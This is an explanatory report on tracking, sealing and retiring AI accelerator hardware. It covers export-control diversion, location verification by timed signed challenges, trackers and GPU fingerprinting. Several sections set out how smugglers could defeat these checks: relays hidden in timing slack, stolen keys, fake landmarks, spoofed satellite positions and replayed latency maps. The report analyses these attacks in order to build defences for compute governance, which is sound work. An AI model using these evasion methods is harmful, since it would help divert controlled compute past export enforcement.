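# Tracking, Tamper Evidence and Secure Retirement of Valuable AI Hardware

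## How AI hardware gets lost, diverted or retired

An AI accelerator is a processor built for training or running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for drawing images but also suited to the arithmetic of neural networks. A single accelerator, or "chip" for short, can cost tens of thousands of dollars and generate revenue for most of a decade. The United States also restricts exports of the most powerful ones. Owners, manufacturers and governments therefore have reason to track accelerators from the factory to the scrapyard.

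Most techniques for tracking, sealing and retiring AI hardware come from older trades. Freight companies put radio tags on cargo, nuclear inspectors put seals on containers, banks keep cryptographic keys in devices that erase them when someone tampers with the device, and recyclers wipe or shred old drives. A modern AI chip can also identify itself over a network by signing a message with a secret key stored inside it. A transponder, in the broad sense, is anything that identifies a piece of hardware by signal, including both radio tags and chips that sign messages. Hardware is diverted when it goes to a place, user or use that was not authorised. This can happen without anyone moving the machine, for instance when its owner rents it over the internet to a customer whom the export licence excludes.

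### Chips, boards, servers and racks

The chip reaches its buyer on a circuit board, together with its memory. A server commonly holds eight chips. *Pyramid AI-Server HGX B300 mit acht Blackwell-Ultra-GPUs* (2026), a German trade notice, describes a typical server that is ten rack units (about 44 centimetres) high and contains eight Nvidia B300 GPUs, two ordinary Intel processors, up to eight terabytes of main memory and several solid-state drives. Its builder, Pyramid, can deliver it only with Nvidia's approval. The largest unit is the rack, a cabinet of linked servers. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors.

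Nvidia has never confirmed list prices for its racks, and estimates from analysts and traders differ. Morgan Stanley estimates one Rubin GPU at $55,000 and a whole Vera Rubin NVL72 rack at $7.8 million, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*. A source in Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* put the same rack at $5 million to $7 million and the older GB200 version at $2.8 million to $3.4 million.

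In spring 2026 an eight-GPU B300 server, which is subject to export controls, cost about $550,000 in the United States and about $1 million in China, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. By 10 October sellers in Shenzhen were asking more than 17 million yuan, or roughly $2.5 million, according to 华尔街见闻's account of the city's grey market, *倒卖B300*. In late November Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reported offers of up to $3.4 million. These are asking prices in a market where much of the stock on offer turns out not to exist, so they are better evidence of demand than of what buyers paid.

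Servers and the parts inside them carry three sorts of identifier. The simplest is the printed serial number, which anyone can read on an unplugged machine and copy with a label printer. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe a 2026 indictment in which US prosecutors allege that men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro staged non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers that had already gone to China.

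A device key, a secret number unique to one chip and stored inside it, is much harder to copy. A checker sends the chip a random number (the challenge), the chip signs it with its key, and the checker tests the signature against the manufacturer's records. The number is new each time, so a recording of an old answer is useless. Firmware identity is a short digest computed from the firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware. The digest changes if anyone alters a single bit. Thousands of servers may share the same firmware, so the digest identifies what a machine is running but not which machine it is. Attestation is a chip's proof of both its identity and its configuration, signed with its device key.

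Engineers can also try to recognise a chip without relying on a stored secret. They measure its hardware fingerprint, a pattern left by manufacturing variation that differs between chips of the same model.

### Why anyone minds

Resale value is the most obvious reason. Computers normally lose most of their price within a few years, but AI chips recently have not. One year after launch, Nvidia's B200 was reselling for 58% more than its original price, according to Silicon Data figures in 聯合新聞網's *不折舊還愈用愈值錢！輝達B200 GPU目前殘值竟比原價高58%*, a Taiwanese news report of September 2026. The older H100 and A100 had also kept far more of their value than a three-year or five-year write-off would predict. A B200 rented for $5.73 an hour at the time, so eight of them rented continuously would earn about $400,000 a year. Cloud companies also plan to use chips for many years. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves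 Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports rental contracts for A100 chips that run into 2029, nine years after deployment.

The data on the machine can also be worth more than the hardware. Its drives may contain customers' data, passwords and keys for the owner's network, and model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a thief who wants them may have no use for the server itself. An owner who writes off a missing server at its book value leaves out the loss of this data.

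Governments worry most about computing power that is unaccounted for. A B300 performs 14 quadrillion operations a second at the low precision that suits running models, and a server has eight of them. If someone diverts that server, its computing power goes to a user who isn't on any licence or customer list. Avellar and Grunewald note that diverted computing power is hard to track or reclaim, which would also make it harder to verify compliance with any future international agreement on AI.

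### One server from factory to scrap

Suppose a company orders one B300 server. Contract manufacturers mount Nvidia's chips on boards, and a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE assembles and tests the machine. (For Vera Rubin, Nvidia plans to take on more of this work by supplying finished trays with processors, memory, power delivery and cooling, which make up about 90% of a server's cost, according to Tom's Hardware.) Theft at this stage is ordinary warehouse theft. Diversion can begin earlier, if the buyer gives a false name or purpose when placing the order.

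Some customers buy directly from Nvidia or the server builder, but many others buy through a distributor and then a reseller. A few large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, take the machines from the builder and pass them to resellers, which are numerous, mostly small and spread around the world. The manufacturer knows less about where the machines go at this stage. Avellar and Grunewald judge that tracing every chip's paperwork through this network would not be feasible, and suggest that auditors trace a random sample through contracts, bills of lading and warehouse receipts. These documents make up the chain of custody, the unbroken record of who held an item, where and in what condition, but a competent forger can produce all of them.

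Between sales, the server sits switched off in crates, trucks and warehouses. A thief can take it, a carrier can mislay it, and a buyer can quietly send it on. The Shenzhen account in 华尔街见闻 gives some idea of how buyers do this. Traders there say that nearly all the servers come in through Hong Kong and go on to machine rooms elsewhere in China, through brokers who rarely meet the owner. Each extra broker further distances the parties from the legal risk. Nobody in this trade wants a custody record, and none could be kept through it. One man spent two months looking for stock and closed no deal. At a warehouse near the border, where visitors could not bring in their phones, a seller offered him one server if he signed for about eight more to be delivered later.

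If the server reaches its intended data centre, its owner, the operator of the building and the user of the computing power may be three different companies. A change in the rules can then lead to its resale, which starts a new chain of custody. On 19 November 2026 a US rule took effect that curbs Chinese firms' remote access to AI chips in other countries. Within a week, Stan (2026), in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, relayed reports of sellers offering thousands of B300s meant for data centres that rent to Chinese customers.

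Repair creates a smaller gap in tracking. A study at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which Avellar and Grunewald cite, found that technicians replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs each year. That is only about five chips a year, so the rate is rough, but at a site with 100,000 GPUs it would mean about 450 replacements a year. After each swap, the inventory is wrong until somebody corrects it. The removed chip is marked as faulty and goes to a shelf or back to a vendor, but it may still compute or hold data. Diverted servers should not appear in the official repair channel, since Nvidia told Reuters that it gives them no service or support.

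Eventually the owner unplugs the server and puts it in storage, where it is easy to lose because nobody is waiting for it. Retirement, or decommissioning, means that the current owner permanently takes hardware out of service for resale, recycling or destruction, though a buyer may put the same machine to work the following week. The used market has become quite organised. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reported that a trading platform opened a market for second-hand chips in July 2026. Before a sale, the owner has to sanitise the machine, which means making its data infeasible to recover by overwriting it, erasing the encryption keys or destroying the medium. Sanitisation deals only with data, so even a perfectly wiped server has residual capability, which is what retired hardware can still do or reveal. The server can still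 compute, transmit and authenticate itself as the same machine.

### Export controls stay with the goods

The hardware remains subject to American law after each of these sales. The Export Administration Regulations, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security enforces, cover the first shipment abroad and every later transfer, including resale between foreign firms. Avellar and Grunewald quote the US government's phrase, "the law follows the goods". The law firm Greenberg Traurig tells clients in *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* that the controls apply to GPU hardware "in perpetuity". A data-centre operator outside the United States breaks the rules if it knowingly buys GPUs that someone else exported without the necessary licence, and it may face liability even for a tenant's machines that it only houses.

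The civil penalty can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a single B300 server at the American price, the maximum is $1.1 million. Criminal penalties can reach $1 million and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a resale by a distributor's customer only if they had "knowledge" that the customer intended to divert the chips. If a transaction shows warning signs, they must ask questions, and they may not deliberately avoid learning the answers. Enforcement against foreign resellers is harder still. The bureau can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but an arrest requires an indictment and usually an extradition, and tracing custody inside the company requires access to its records. The legal duty applies to every resale of a server, but the information needed to enforce it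 often remains with the first buyer.

### Without power, on a network, or retired

Which tools can help depends on the server's condition. In transit or in storage, a server has no power, so any tracking device must have its own power source or need none. When the server is running on a network, it can respond to queries about itself. After retirement it may be in either state, but the former owner has usually lost the right to query it and has to rely on the sanitisation, custody record and proof of destruction from before the handover.

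The common kinds of transponder divide along the same line.

| Transponder | Power source | Range | What it can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive radio tag | None of its own; draws power from the reader's radio signal | Centimetres to roughly 10 metres | An identity number; the reader adds the place and time |
| Bluetooth tag | Small battery, lasting months to years | Tens of metres, to a phone or fixed receiver | An identity number; its position is an estimate from whichever device picked it up |
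| Satellite-positioning tracker with a cellular link | Larger battery, lasting days to years depending on how often it reports | Anywhere with satellite reception and a mobile network | Its own position and the time; on some models temperature, shock or light |
| Chip answering a signed challenge | The server's own supply | Any distance over a network | The chip's identity and firmware; with timing, a limit on its distance |

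Strictly, a tracker is a self-powered device attached to goods that works out its position and reports it by radio. In the table, the term means the satellite-positioning kind. Steel cases and shipping containers weaken the signals of all the radio devices. A more basic weakness is that a tag or tracker identifies only itself. If someone peels it off, leaves it on the warehouse shelf and takes the hardware, it will keep reporting the expected location.

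The chip's key cannot be removed in this way, and it is the basis of location verification, which checks a claim about where a chip is. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a challenge and times the answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer means that the chip is near the server. The method works only once the chip is installed, powered and connected, so Avellar and Grunewald point out that it would not detect a diversion in transit while it was happening. At best, it would show afterwards that a chip had failed to appear where it should.

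### Evidence, resistance and response

Signals can identify and locate a device, but they don't show whether someone has opened its case. The terms "tamper-resistant" and "tamper-evident" are easy to confuse, and the security company Entrust uses both for its nShield hardware security modules, which guard cryptographic keys. Entrust's *Physical Security* describes the tamper-resistant part as a coat of hard epoxy over the circuitry, which makes the components difficult to reach. The tamper-evident part is a holographic seal across the lid of one model. The seal doesn't prevent anyone from opening the lid, but doing so should leave cuts or tears in the foil, which can be found if someone inspects the seal and knows what an intact one looks like.

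Tamper-responsive hardware acts when it detects interference. Two of Entrust's nShield models monitor their temperature and voltage, and if either becomes abnormal, the module erases its unprotected secrets, stops working and flashes a code on a small light. But if the battery in one of them, the Solo XC, fails or is removed, the module can't erase the secrets until it next receives mains power, and if it is too badly damaged to start, it never erases them. Entrust therefore tells customers to watch for the right sequence of flashes and to destroy the unit if it doesn't appear.

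## What a signal can prove about where a device is

Signals give two kinds of evidence about location. A timed reply from a running chip limits how far away the chip can be. A tracker reports a position, which is far more precise but much easier to fake.

### From an answer time to a distance

Let *t* be the round-trip time between the landmark server's challenge and the chip's signed answer. If signals travel at speed *v*, the chip can be no farther away than

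*r* = *t* × *v* / 2

The division by two accounts for the signal's trip out and back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If an answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 kilometres in total, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. Every extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to this limit. The time the chip spends computing its signature also counts towards *t*, which makes the limit looser but still valid.

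Asher Brass and Onni Aarne applied this reasoning to AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They imagine a landmark in Osaka and use one-way times, so they don't halve the result. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 933 kilometres. That is more than double the actual distance of about 400 kilometres, but the circle includes only part of North Korea and none of China, so it still tells an export official what they would want to know. If the buyer resells the chip to a company in Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds and the limit grows to 4,848 kilometres, a circle that covers Japan and most of China.

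One landmark is often too few. Suppose an owner claims to keep a server in Bangkok, and three landmarks time its answers. The example below uses real geography but invented times.

| Landmark | Round trip | Chip lies within | Part of China inside the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 21 ms | 2,100 km | Southern Hainan and smaller islands |
| Mumbai | 36 ms | 3,600 km | Most of the west, including Tibet |
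| Manila | 26 ms | 2,600 km | The south and much of the east coast |

Each circle includes some of China, but no part of China lies inside all three. The circles overlap across most of Thailand and parts of its neighbours. The answers therefore prove that the chip is outside China, but they are equally consistent with Bangkok and a site over the border in Cambodia. If the export licence covered Thailand alone, the verifier would need closer landmarks.

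IAPS distinguishes proving that a chip is outside a forbidden country from finding a chip that could be anywhere, and treats the first problem as easier. The hard cases are near borders. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 kilometres from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a landmark in Gdansk would have to receive the signed answer within one millisecond to rule Kaliningrad out.

The verifier also has to choose *v*, the assumed signal speed. Radio and laser links through air or space carry signals at nearly the vacuum speed of light, 300,000 kilometres a second, and a determined smuggler might use one. Using the vacuum speed gives a distance limit that no faster link can break, but a 10-millisecond reply then shows only that the device is within 1,500 kilometres, instead of 1,000. After trying this stricter calculation on real ping times, Brass and Aarne thought that chips close to a landmark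 might fail it more than half the time because the internet is slow. They would start with the speed in fibre and change it if fast private links proved a serious problem.

### Why a slow answer proves little

A fast answer shows that the chip is near, but a slow one can also come from a nearby chip, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. According to IAPS, the average round trip takes about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai and about 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times farther away. The formula turns the Shanghai time into a radius of 35,600 kilometres, which covers the whole planet.

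Owners can also deliberately delay the answers. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, call round-trip time "one-sided evidence" because whoever runs the machine can add delay but can't remove the signal's travel time. The simplest defence is for the verifier to treat the location as unproven if an answer takes longer than an agreed time, whatever the reason. A chip that answers every landmark slowly could be almost anywhere, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that such a vague result would itself look suspicious.

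Added delay does more damage when the verifier estimates a device's position than when it only limits how far away the device can be. Many geolocation programs convert each delay into an estimated distance and look for the point that fits all the estimates. Someone who delays the answers to some landmarks more than others can move that point. IAPS cites a 2010 study in which such attacks moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometres with a 74% chance of escaping detection. If each delay is used only to draw a circle of maximum distance around a landmark, the same attack makes some circles bigger, but the true position stays inside all of them.

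The circles that physics justifies are so large that verifiers are tempted to draw smaller ones. An unsigned implementation outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests having landmarks ping each other regularly to measure what distance usually corresponds to a given delay. Each landmark would then ping the chip about 20 times and keep only the fastest result, which is the one least delayed by congestion.

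This gives a better estimate but assumes that the chip is connected through the public internet. Private "dark" fibre, which a customer leases for its own traffic, avoids the public internet's congestion and detours, so a chip on such a line would seem closer than it is. Brass and Aarne put the rent at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, or about $7,800 to $117,000 a month between Kaliningrad and Gdansk. Someone with a hall full of diverted servers could afford that. A private line would not make the chip seem closer than it is under the basic formula, since light travels no faster in private fibre than in public fibre.

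### Relays, decoys and stolen keys

All of this assumes that the answer comes from the right chip. Suppose the chip is in a forbidden country and its owner puts an ordinary computer right next to the landmark. If the landmark timed a plain ping, that computer could reply at once. This is the relay problem, and the remedy is to time the signed answer itself. The nearby computer doesn't have the chip's key, so it must forward the challenge to the distant chip and wait for the signature, which delays the answer by the full time of the detour. A system that timed an unsigned ping and checked the signature separately would not detect the relay.

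Even with identity bound to timing in this way, a smuggler can hide a relay's detour in the gap between the fastest honest answer and the slowest one the verifier accepts. The verifier has to allow this gap because honest answers vary in timing. By the same arithmetic as before, each millisecond of it hides about 100 kilometres of fibre. In *5G CATS*, Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) simulated a chip that answers over a mobile network through a radio in its own package. The gap was 39.28 milliseconds on an ordinary 5G cell, enough to hide a detour of about 3,900 kilometres. A faster class of 5G service cut it to 2.60 milliseconds, or about 260 kilometres. The simulated cell served one device and carried no other traffic, so the gap might be larger in a busy data centre.

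A stolen key defeats the scheme, because a decoy near the landmark can then sign every challenge without forwarding it to the real chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) notes that Nvidia didn't design its current key protection to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. Laboratories have extracted secrets from other chips with ion beams and laser microscopes. Tee and Happel propose replacing the key with a hardware fingerprint. Before sale, the manufacturer runs a program on each chip with many random starting numbers and records the results. Later the landmark sends one of the unused starting numbers, and only the genuine chip should be able to produce the matching result in time.

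However, a fingerprint may identify the chip very well and still be a poor way to measure distance on its own, because that program takes so long to run. Each run of the prototype takes about 2.9 seconds. If a smuggler ran it just 1% faster, for instance by raising the chip's clock speed, the 29 milliseconds saved would be enough to hide an extra 2,900 kilometres of distance.

Better protection for the key would avoid this difficulty. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for adding security hardware to AI chips, notes that location checks need only a device that can reliably prove its identity. It also describes a more private version in which the chip contacts the landmarks, does the timing itself and discloses only that it is in a permitted area. But the chip must then verify that the landmarks are genuine. Scott Best of the chip-security firm Rambus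 explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that an operator can set up fake ones in a private data centre. The chip would then measure an acceptable 5 milliseconds to a server impersonating Google's. The landmarks therefore have to sign their messages too.

Attackers also have reason to target the landmarks, because whoever controls one can report any timing they like. IAPS cites a 2021 study in which attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the calculated position by about 700 kilometres. This is a reason not to put landmarks inside the countries under suspicion, even though nearby landmarks give the best measurements.

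### What the landmarks would cost

The scheme needs little new equipment. Recent Nvidia and AMD chips already contain security processors that could probably store the key and sign the challenges, so the manufacturer would mainly need to write new firmware. Nvidia has been developing its own service on this principle. Brass and Aarne estimated that a software-only scheme would need several dozen landmark servers at most and cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. In a footnote, they give extremely tentative estimates of $1,500 to $3,000 to set up each server and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run it. For 36 servers over three years, that comes to $270,000 to $810,000.

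Avellar and Grunewald, citing the same report, give a much higher estimate of under $1 million for the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The annual figure matches an IAPS estimate in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. So the two estimates describe different networks, and the more expensive one has several times as many servers and a far higher cost per server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still quotes the lower estimate. The difference matters less than it seems, because $12.5 million would buy only about 23 B300 servers at the American price.

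### Positions from satellites, masts and phones

Trackers can locate the chip during the weeks when it has no power. The most precise kind receives signals from navigation satellites, each of which broadcasts the time and its own orbit. The receiver compares the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites to calculate its three coordinates and the error in its own clock. IAPS puts the usual accuracy at 3 to 100 metres.

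Mobile networks give a coarser position. The tracker or the network records which masts are in range and how strong their signals are, which locates the device to within about 50 to 500 metres in most cities and less precisely where masts are far apart. Wi-Fi networks can be used the same way if somebody has mapped them. Mike Borza of the chip-design company Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that Google's map of them, made some years ago, is now quite obsolete.

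A Bluetooth tag gets a position only when a phone in the tag's network passes within range and uploads the tag's number with the phone's position. This works well on a city street, but in a remote warehouse that nobody visits, the last known position may be weeks old.

Metal interferes most with satellite positioning, because the signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground. A closed steel container blocks nearly all of the signal. Concrete roofs and rows of metal racks have much the same effect, so a satellite receiver inside a data centre often can't get a fix. Mobile signals come from closer and stronger transmitters and get through more often, especially if the tracker is near a door or a ventilation slot. At sea, a tracker on the outside of a container has a clear view of the satellites but no mobile mast in range. It can store its positions and send them when the ship reaches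 port, but by then they may be two weeks old.

A position report is also fairly cheap to forge. IAPS cites researchers who built equipment for about $200 that imitates satellite signals and makes a receiver calculate the wrong location. It also cites a demonstrated attack on network-based location that cost less than $120. Anyone who finds the tracker can use such equipment, or move the tracker to where the device is supposed to be. Trackers are therefore most useful against people who don't know about them.

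### How long the battery lasts

Battery life limits how often a tracker can report. Battery life in days is the energy in the battery divided by the energy used each day, which is the number of daily reports times the energy per report, plus the energy the device uses while asleep.

*Efficient Transmission Scheme for LEO Satellite-Based NB-IoT* (2024) gives suitable figures for a small device on NB-IoT, a low-power mobile standard, in the worst reception the standard allows. The figures are modelling assumptions, not measurements. Sending 200 bytes takes 1.006 seconds at 543 milliwatts, or 0.55 joules. A satellite position fix takes 2 seconds at 37 milliwatts, or 0.07 joules, so one report uses 0.62 joules. The battery holds 5 watt-hours, or 18,000 joules. If the sleeping device draws 15 microwatts (an assumption added here), sleep uses another 1.3 joules a day.

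| Reporting interval | Energy per day | Battery life |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 180 J | 100 days |
| 1 hour | 16.2 J | 3 years |
| 1 day | 1.9 J | 26 years on paper |

No small battery will last 26 years, since it loses charge even when unused and the calculation leaves out failed transmissions and time spent listening for the network. The hourly figure looks about right. *Exploring the Performance Boundaries of NB-IoT* (2018) gives two to three years for hourly reports from a somewhat smaller battery (1 ampere-hour), without satellite positioning. At one report a day, sleep accounts for two-thirds of the energy. *Dissecting Energy Consumption of NB-IoT Devices Empirically* (2020) also found that deep sleep uses most of the energy, because the device spends most of its life in that state.

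This budget assumes a two-second fix, which requires the receiver to find the satellites almost immediately. Inside a steel container it may keep searching, and five minutes of searching uses 11 joules, as much energy as 18 complete reports. A tracker that did this every hour would drain its battery in about 67 days instead of three years, without ever obtaining a position. A well-designed tracker stops searching early and sends the names of nearby masts instead. For a server in long-term storage, one report a day is probably better, but a theft could then go unnoticed for most of a day even if everything works.

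### What silence means

Every chip eventually stops reporting. It may have broken down, or someone may have switched it off, put it in storage, disconnected it from the network or hidden it. These all look the same from the landmark. A tracker can also go silent because its battery is flat or it is inside a steel container. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that silence is still informative. Going offline doesn't prove that a chip has been smuggled, but it ends the proof that it hasn't been, and officials with few investigators would at least know which chips to look into.

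A verification scheme needs a rule for answers that don't arrive in time, and a harsh rule penalizes honest owners. Rajaraman and colleagues set out to improve a design in which a chip erases its own key after one failed check. They set the time limit so that about one honest answer in 1,000 would be too slow, then applied that design's rule to their simulated answer times. Within 1,000 checks, the rule had permanently disabled 11 of 20 honest chips.

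One proposal gives each chip a short-lived permission to run, which the chip renews each time it passes a location check. If it misses a check, it stops computing until it passes again. The verifier raises an alarm only after nine misses in the last 1,000 checks. If misses occur independently, a chip that is where it should be should set off the alarm in about one in a million runs of 1,000 checks. But misses often won't be independent, since a damaged cable or a failed radio mast would cause a long series of them and set off the alarm for every chip in the building. The main attraction of the scheme is that a hidden chip would be useless to whoever was hiding it. The scheme would also require a radio and a lock inside the chip package.

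Without such a lock, a chip's failure to respond is only grounds for an inquiry. The unsigned outline recommends repeating the measurements over hours or days before flagging a chip, and requiring owners to report when they resell or retire one. The rule also has to allow for new machines still in transit, so missed responses should count only from an agreed installation date.

Bayes' rule shows how much a silent chip should worry anyone. All the inputs here are assumptions. Take 10,000 exported chips, of which 1% have been diverted. Suppose that 90% of diverted chips stay silent for 30 days, and that 2% of honestly held chips do the same because of repairs, storage or network changes. The probability that a silent chip is a diverted one is then

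(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 0.31

Out of 10,000 chips, 90 of the 100 diverted ones send no signal for a month, and neither do 198 of the 9,900 that were not diverted. A month of silence therefore raises the probability that a chip was diverted from 1% to 31%, which justifies a telephone call and perhaps a visit, but hardly a penalty. If only one chip in 1,000 had been diverted, the probability after a month of silence would be about 4%.

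The result depends heavily on how often chips that haven't been diverted go quiet, and nobody seems to have published that figure. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, breakdowns alone would silence only about four of these chips in a month, and the probability of diversion would rise to 96%. Network changes and putting chips in storage probably silence far more. They also tend to silence whole servers at once, so eight quiet chips in one server should count as a single piece of evidence.

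Reports from owners would help to distinguish diverted chips from those that are silent for legitimate reasons. If honest owners explained 90% of their silent chips and diverters explained none, about 110 silent chips would remain unexplained, and 82% of them would be diverted. But diverters can file false reports. If they falsely reported half of the diverted chips as being in storage, 45 diverted chips would be counted as explained, along with 178 chips whose explanations were true. About one in five of the explained chips would then be diverted, and inspectors could find them only by opening some of the crates.

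## What measurements on real chips have shown

People with physical access to a chip can sometimes extract its stored key, so researchers have been trying to recognise chips by their behaviour instead. Two methods of fingerprinting AI accelerators this way appeared in 2026. One races parts of a chip against each other, and the other measures how long each part waits for memory. Both need only ordinary software, and their inventors tested them on rented chips.

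### A race to a counter

A GPU divides its work among many processing units called streaming multiprocessors, of which an Nvidia H200 has 132. In the method that Tee and Happel tested, one thread (a single sequence of instructions) on each unit reads a shared counter and adds one to it. Only one thread can do this at a time, so the number each thread reads is its place in the queue. The order differs somewhat from chip to chip, even within one model. The program repeats this for many rounds and joins the results into one long fingerprint.

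With each challenge, the landmark server sends a seed, a random starting number that determines which thread each unit enters in each round and how long that thread waits before it starts. A new seed produces a different race, so a saved answer to an old challenge is useless. Tee and Happel tested 16 seeds on eight GPUs and found that different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

Enrolment, the recording of each chip's answers before sale, could take a lot of factory time. Tee and Happel compared each check with eight earlier runs, and a run takes about 2.9 seconds. At that rate, storing enough seeds for daily checks over five years would take nearly 12 hours per chip, and weekly checks would need about 1.7 hours. The stored answers would also have to be kept as secret as a key, because anyone who copied them could pass the checks without the chip.

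### What 24 chips can establish

The main test used 24 rented H200s, two seeds and 10 runs of each seed on each chip, for 480 runs in all. Eight of every 10 runs served as the enrolled reference and the other two as checks. For each check, the software added up the differences from each chip's references with the same seed and chose the chip with the smallest total. It chose correctly 98.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 97.3% to 99.5%. Some runs were far from their chip's usual pattern. When Tee and Happel used pairs of runs and kept the better match, accuracy rose to 100%, with an interval of 98.5% to 100%.

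Running the check a second time seems to justify the extra three seconds, because with single runs, a chip checked once a day would be mistaken for another about four times a year.

The intervals describe repeated runs better than they describe the population of chips. They are about as wide as 480 independent runs and 240 independent pairs would give, but the runs came from only 24 chips, with 20 runs each. Those chips make only 276 different pairs. Even if no two chips looked alike, the true share of look-alike pairs could still be around 1%, which would give each chip in a register of 100,000 about 1,000 look-alikes. The true share may be far lower, but a test this small can't show that. Tee and Happel expect that a larger population would need more runs per chip, both at enrolment and at each check.

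Timing is a worse problem, because a run 1% faster could hide about 2,900 kilometres. To limit the hidden distance to 100 kilometres, the verifier would have to be sure that nobody could make the program even 0.04% faster. A shorter race would help, since 1% of a 29-millisecond run hides only 29 kilometres, but it would have a hundredth of the rounds to average over, and its accuracy is unknown. For now, this fingerprint can help establish which chip answered but not where the chip was.

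Nobody has yet shown that the fingerprint lasts, either. Tee and Happel leave to future work whether it survives transport, power cycling, temperature changes and years of use. They rented the chips, so each one presumably stayed in its own server, and part of the fingerprint may come from the server's software or cooling. Moving a few chips between servers would be an obvious next experiment.

They also developed the program by trial and error, because Nvidia doesn't publish enough about the inside of its chips. This makes it hard to say how difficult the race would be to simulate. They propose developing many fingerprinting programs and holding some back, so that a smuggler who had defeated all the known ones could still face a new one at the next check.

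### A map of delays inside the chip

The second fingerprint relies on distance inside the chip. Some processing units are closer than others to a given part of the memory, so their reads from it finish sooner. Alpay and Alpay measured one unit at a time, so that traffic from one wouldn't slow another. Each unit performed a chain of memory reads, each dependent on the one before, and counted the clock cycles taken. Repeating the measurement for every unit and many places in memory gives a table of delays, called a latency map.

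The map changes very little over several hours of heavy use. Alpay and Alpay kept an RTX 5090, a consumer card, at full load for six hours and took 358 maps. The delay for one unit typically varied by 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025% of the average delay, and every map had a correlation of more than 0.9997 with the first. This is good evidence that a busy chip can be recognised later the same day, but the card stayed at about 62°C, and the test doesn't show how the map would change after three years of use or a week in a cold warehouse.

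Alpay and Alpay also report that their software assigned measurements to the right one of two chips with 100% accuracy. However, the chips were different products, an RTX 5090 with 170 active units and an RTX PRO 6000 with 188, so they could be told apart by counting the units. Although the software used only the shape of the delays and not such obvious differences, the result doesn't show that two chips of the same model can be told apart. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and cite earlier work for the claim that they can.

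The map is better established as a test of a chip's model. A V100, from 2017, appeared as a single block. An H200 split into two halves of 66 units, and a B200 into two halves of 74, because Nvidia builds the B200 from two joined pieces of silicon. Crossing between them took 30 extra cycles, more than 300 times the usual variation. A customer who pays for a B200 and gets an older chip could use the map to detect the substitution without trusting the name the machine reports.

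### Two chips of the same model

Researchers had already found that GPUs of the same model differ measurably. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2026), the extended version of a study first published in 2022, told apart devices with identical hardware and software from inside a web browser. The researchers were studying online privacy and how to detect website visitors who lie about their graphics hardware.

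Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, made the comparison missing from the latency-map work by measuring two L40s, data-centre GPUs with 142 active units each. The two chips had almost the same average delay, about 278 cycles, but their latency maps had a correlation of only 0.63, and a classifier told them apart every time. After an hour at full load, the map still matched the one taken when the chip was idle.

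The comparison covered only two chips, though, and they were in different machines with different driver versions. Alpay and Başaran think the chips differ probably because of both manufacturing variation and the choice of disabled units, since an L40 has 144 units and Nvidia turns off two. If the disabled pair accounted for the whole difference, there could be at most 10,296 distinct patterns, and in a batch of only 120 chips there would be at least an even chance that two had the same one.

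Their study also shows that a chip's workload matters at enrolment. They trained a classifier to recognise individual units on an idle L40 from the fine detail of their delays. When the same chip was busy, the classifier identified only 8.5% correctly. Retraining it on measurements under load brought this back to 91.4%. Each unit's average delay hardly changed, so a fingerprint built on averages should be safer, but manufacturers would still be wise to enrol each chip both idle and busy.

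The map is probably easier to forge than the race, because it has no seed and hardly changes, so an owner who has measured it once can send the same measurements again. Asking about new places in memory might not help much, because the map is regular. Alpay and Başaran took 36,352 delay readings on one L40, and a formula with about 800 fitted numbers reproduces 98% of the variation in them. A smuggler with that formula could calculate plausible delays for places that nobody had asked about before.

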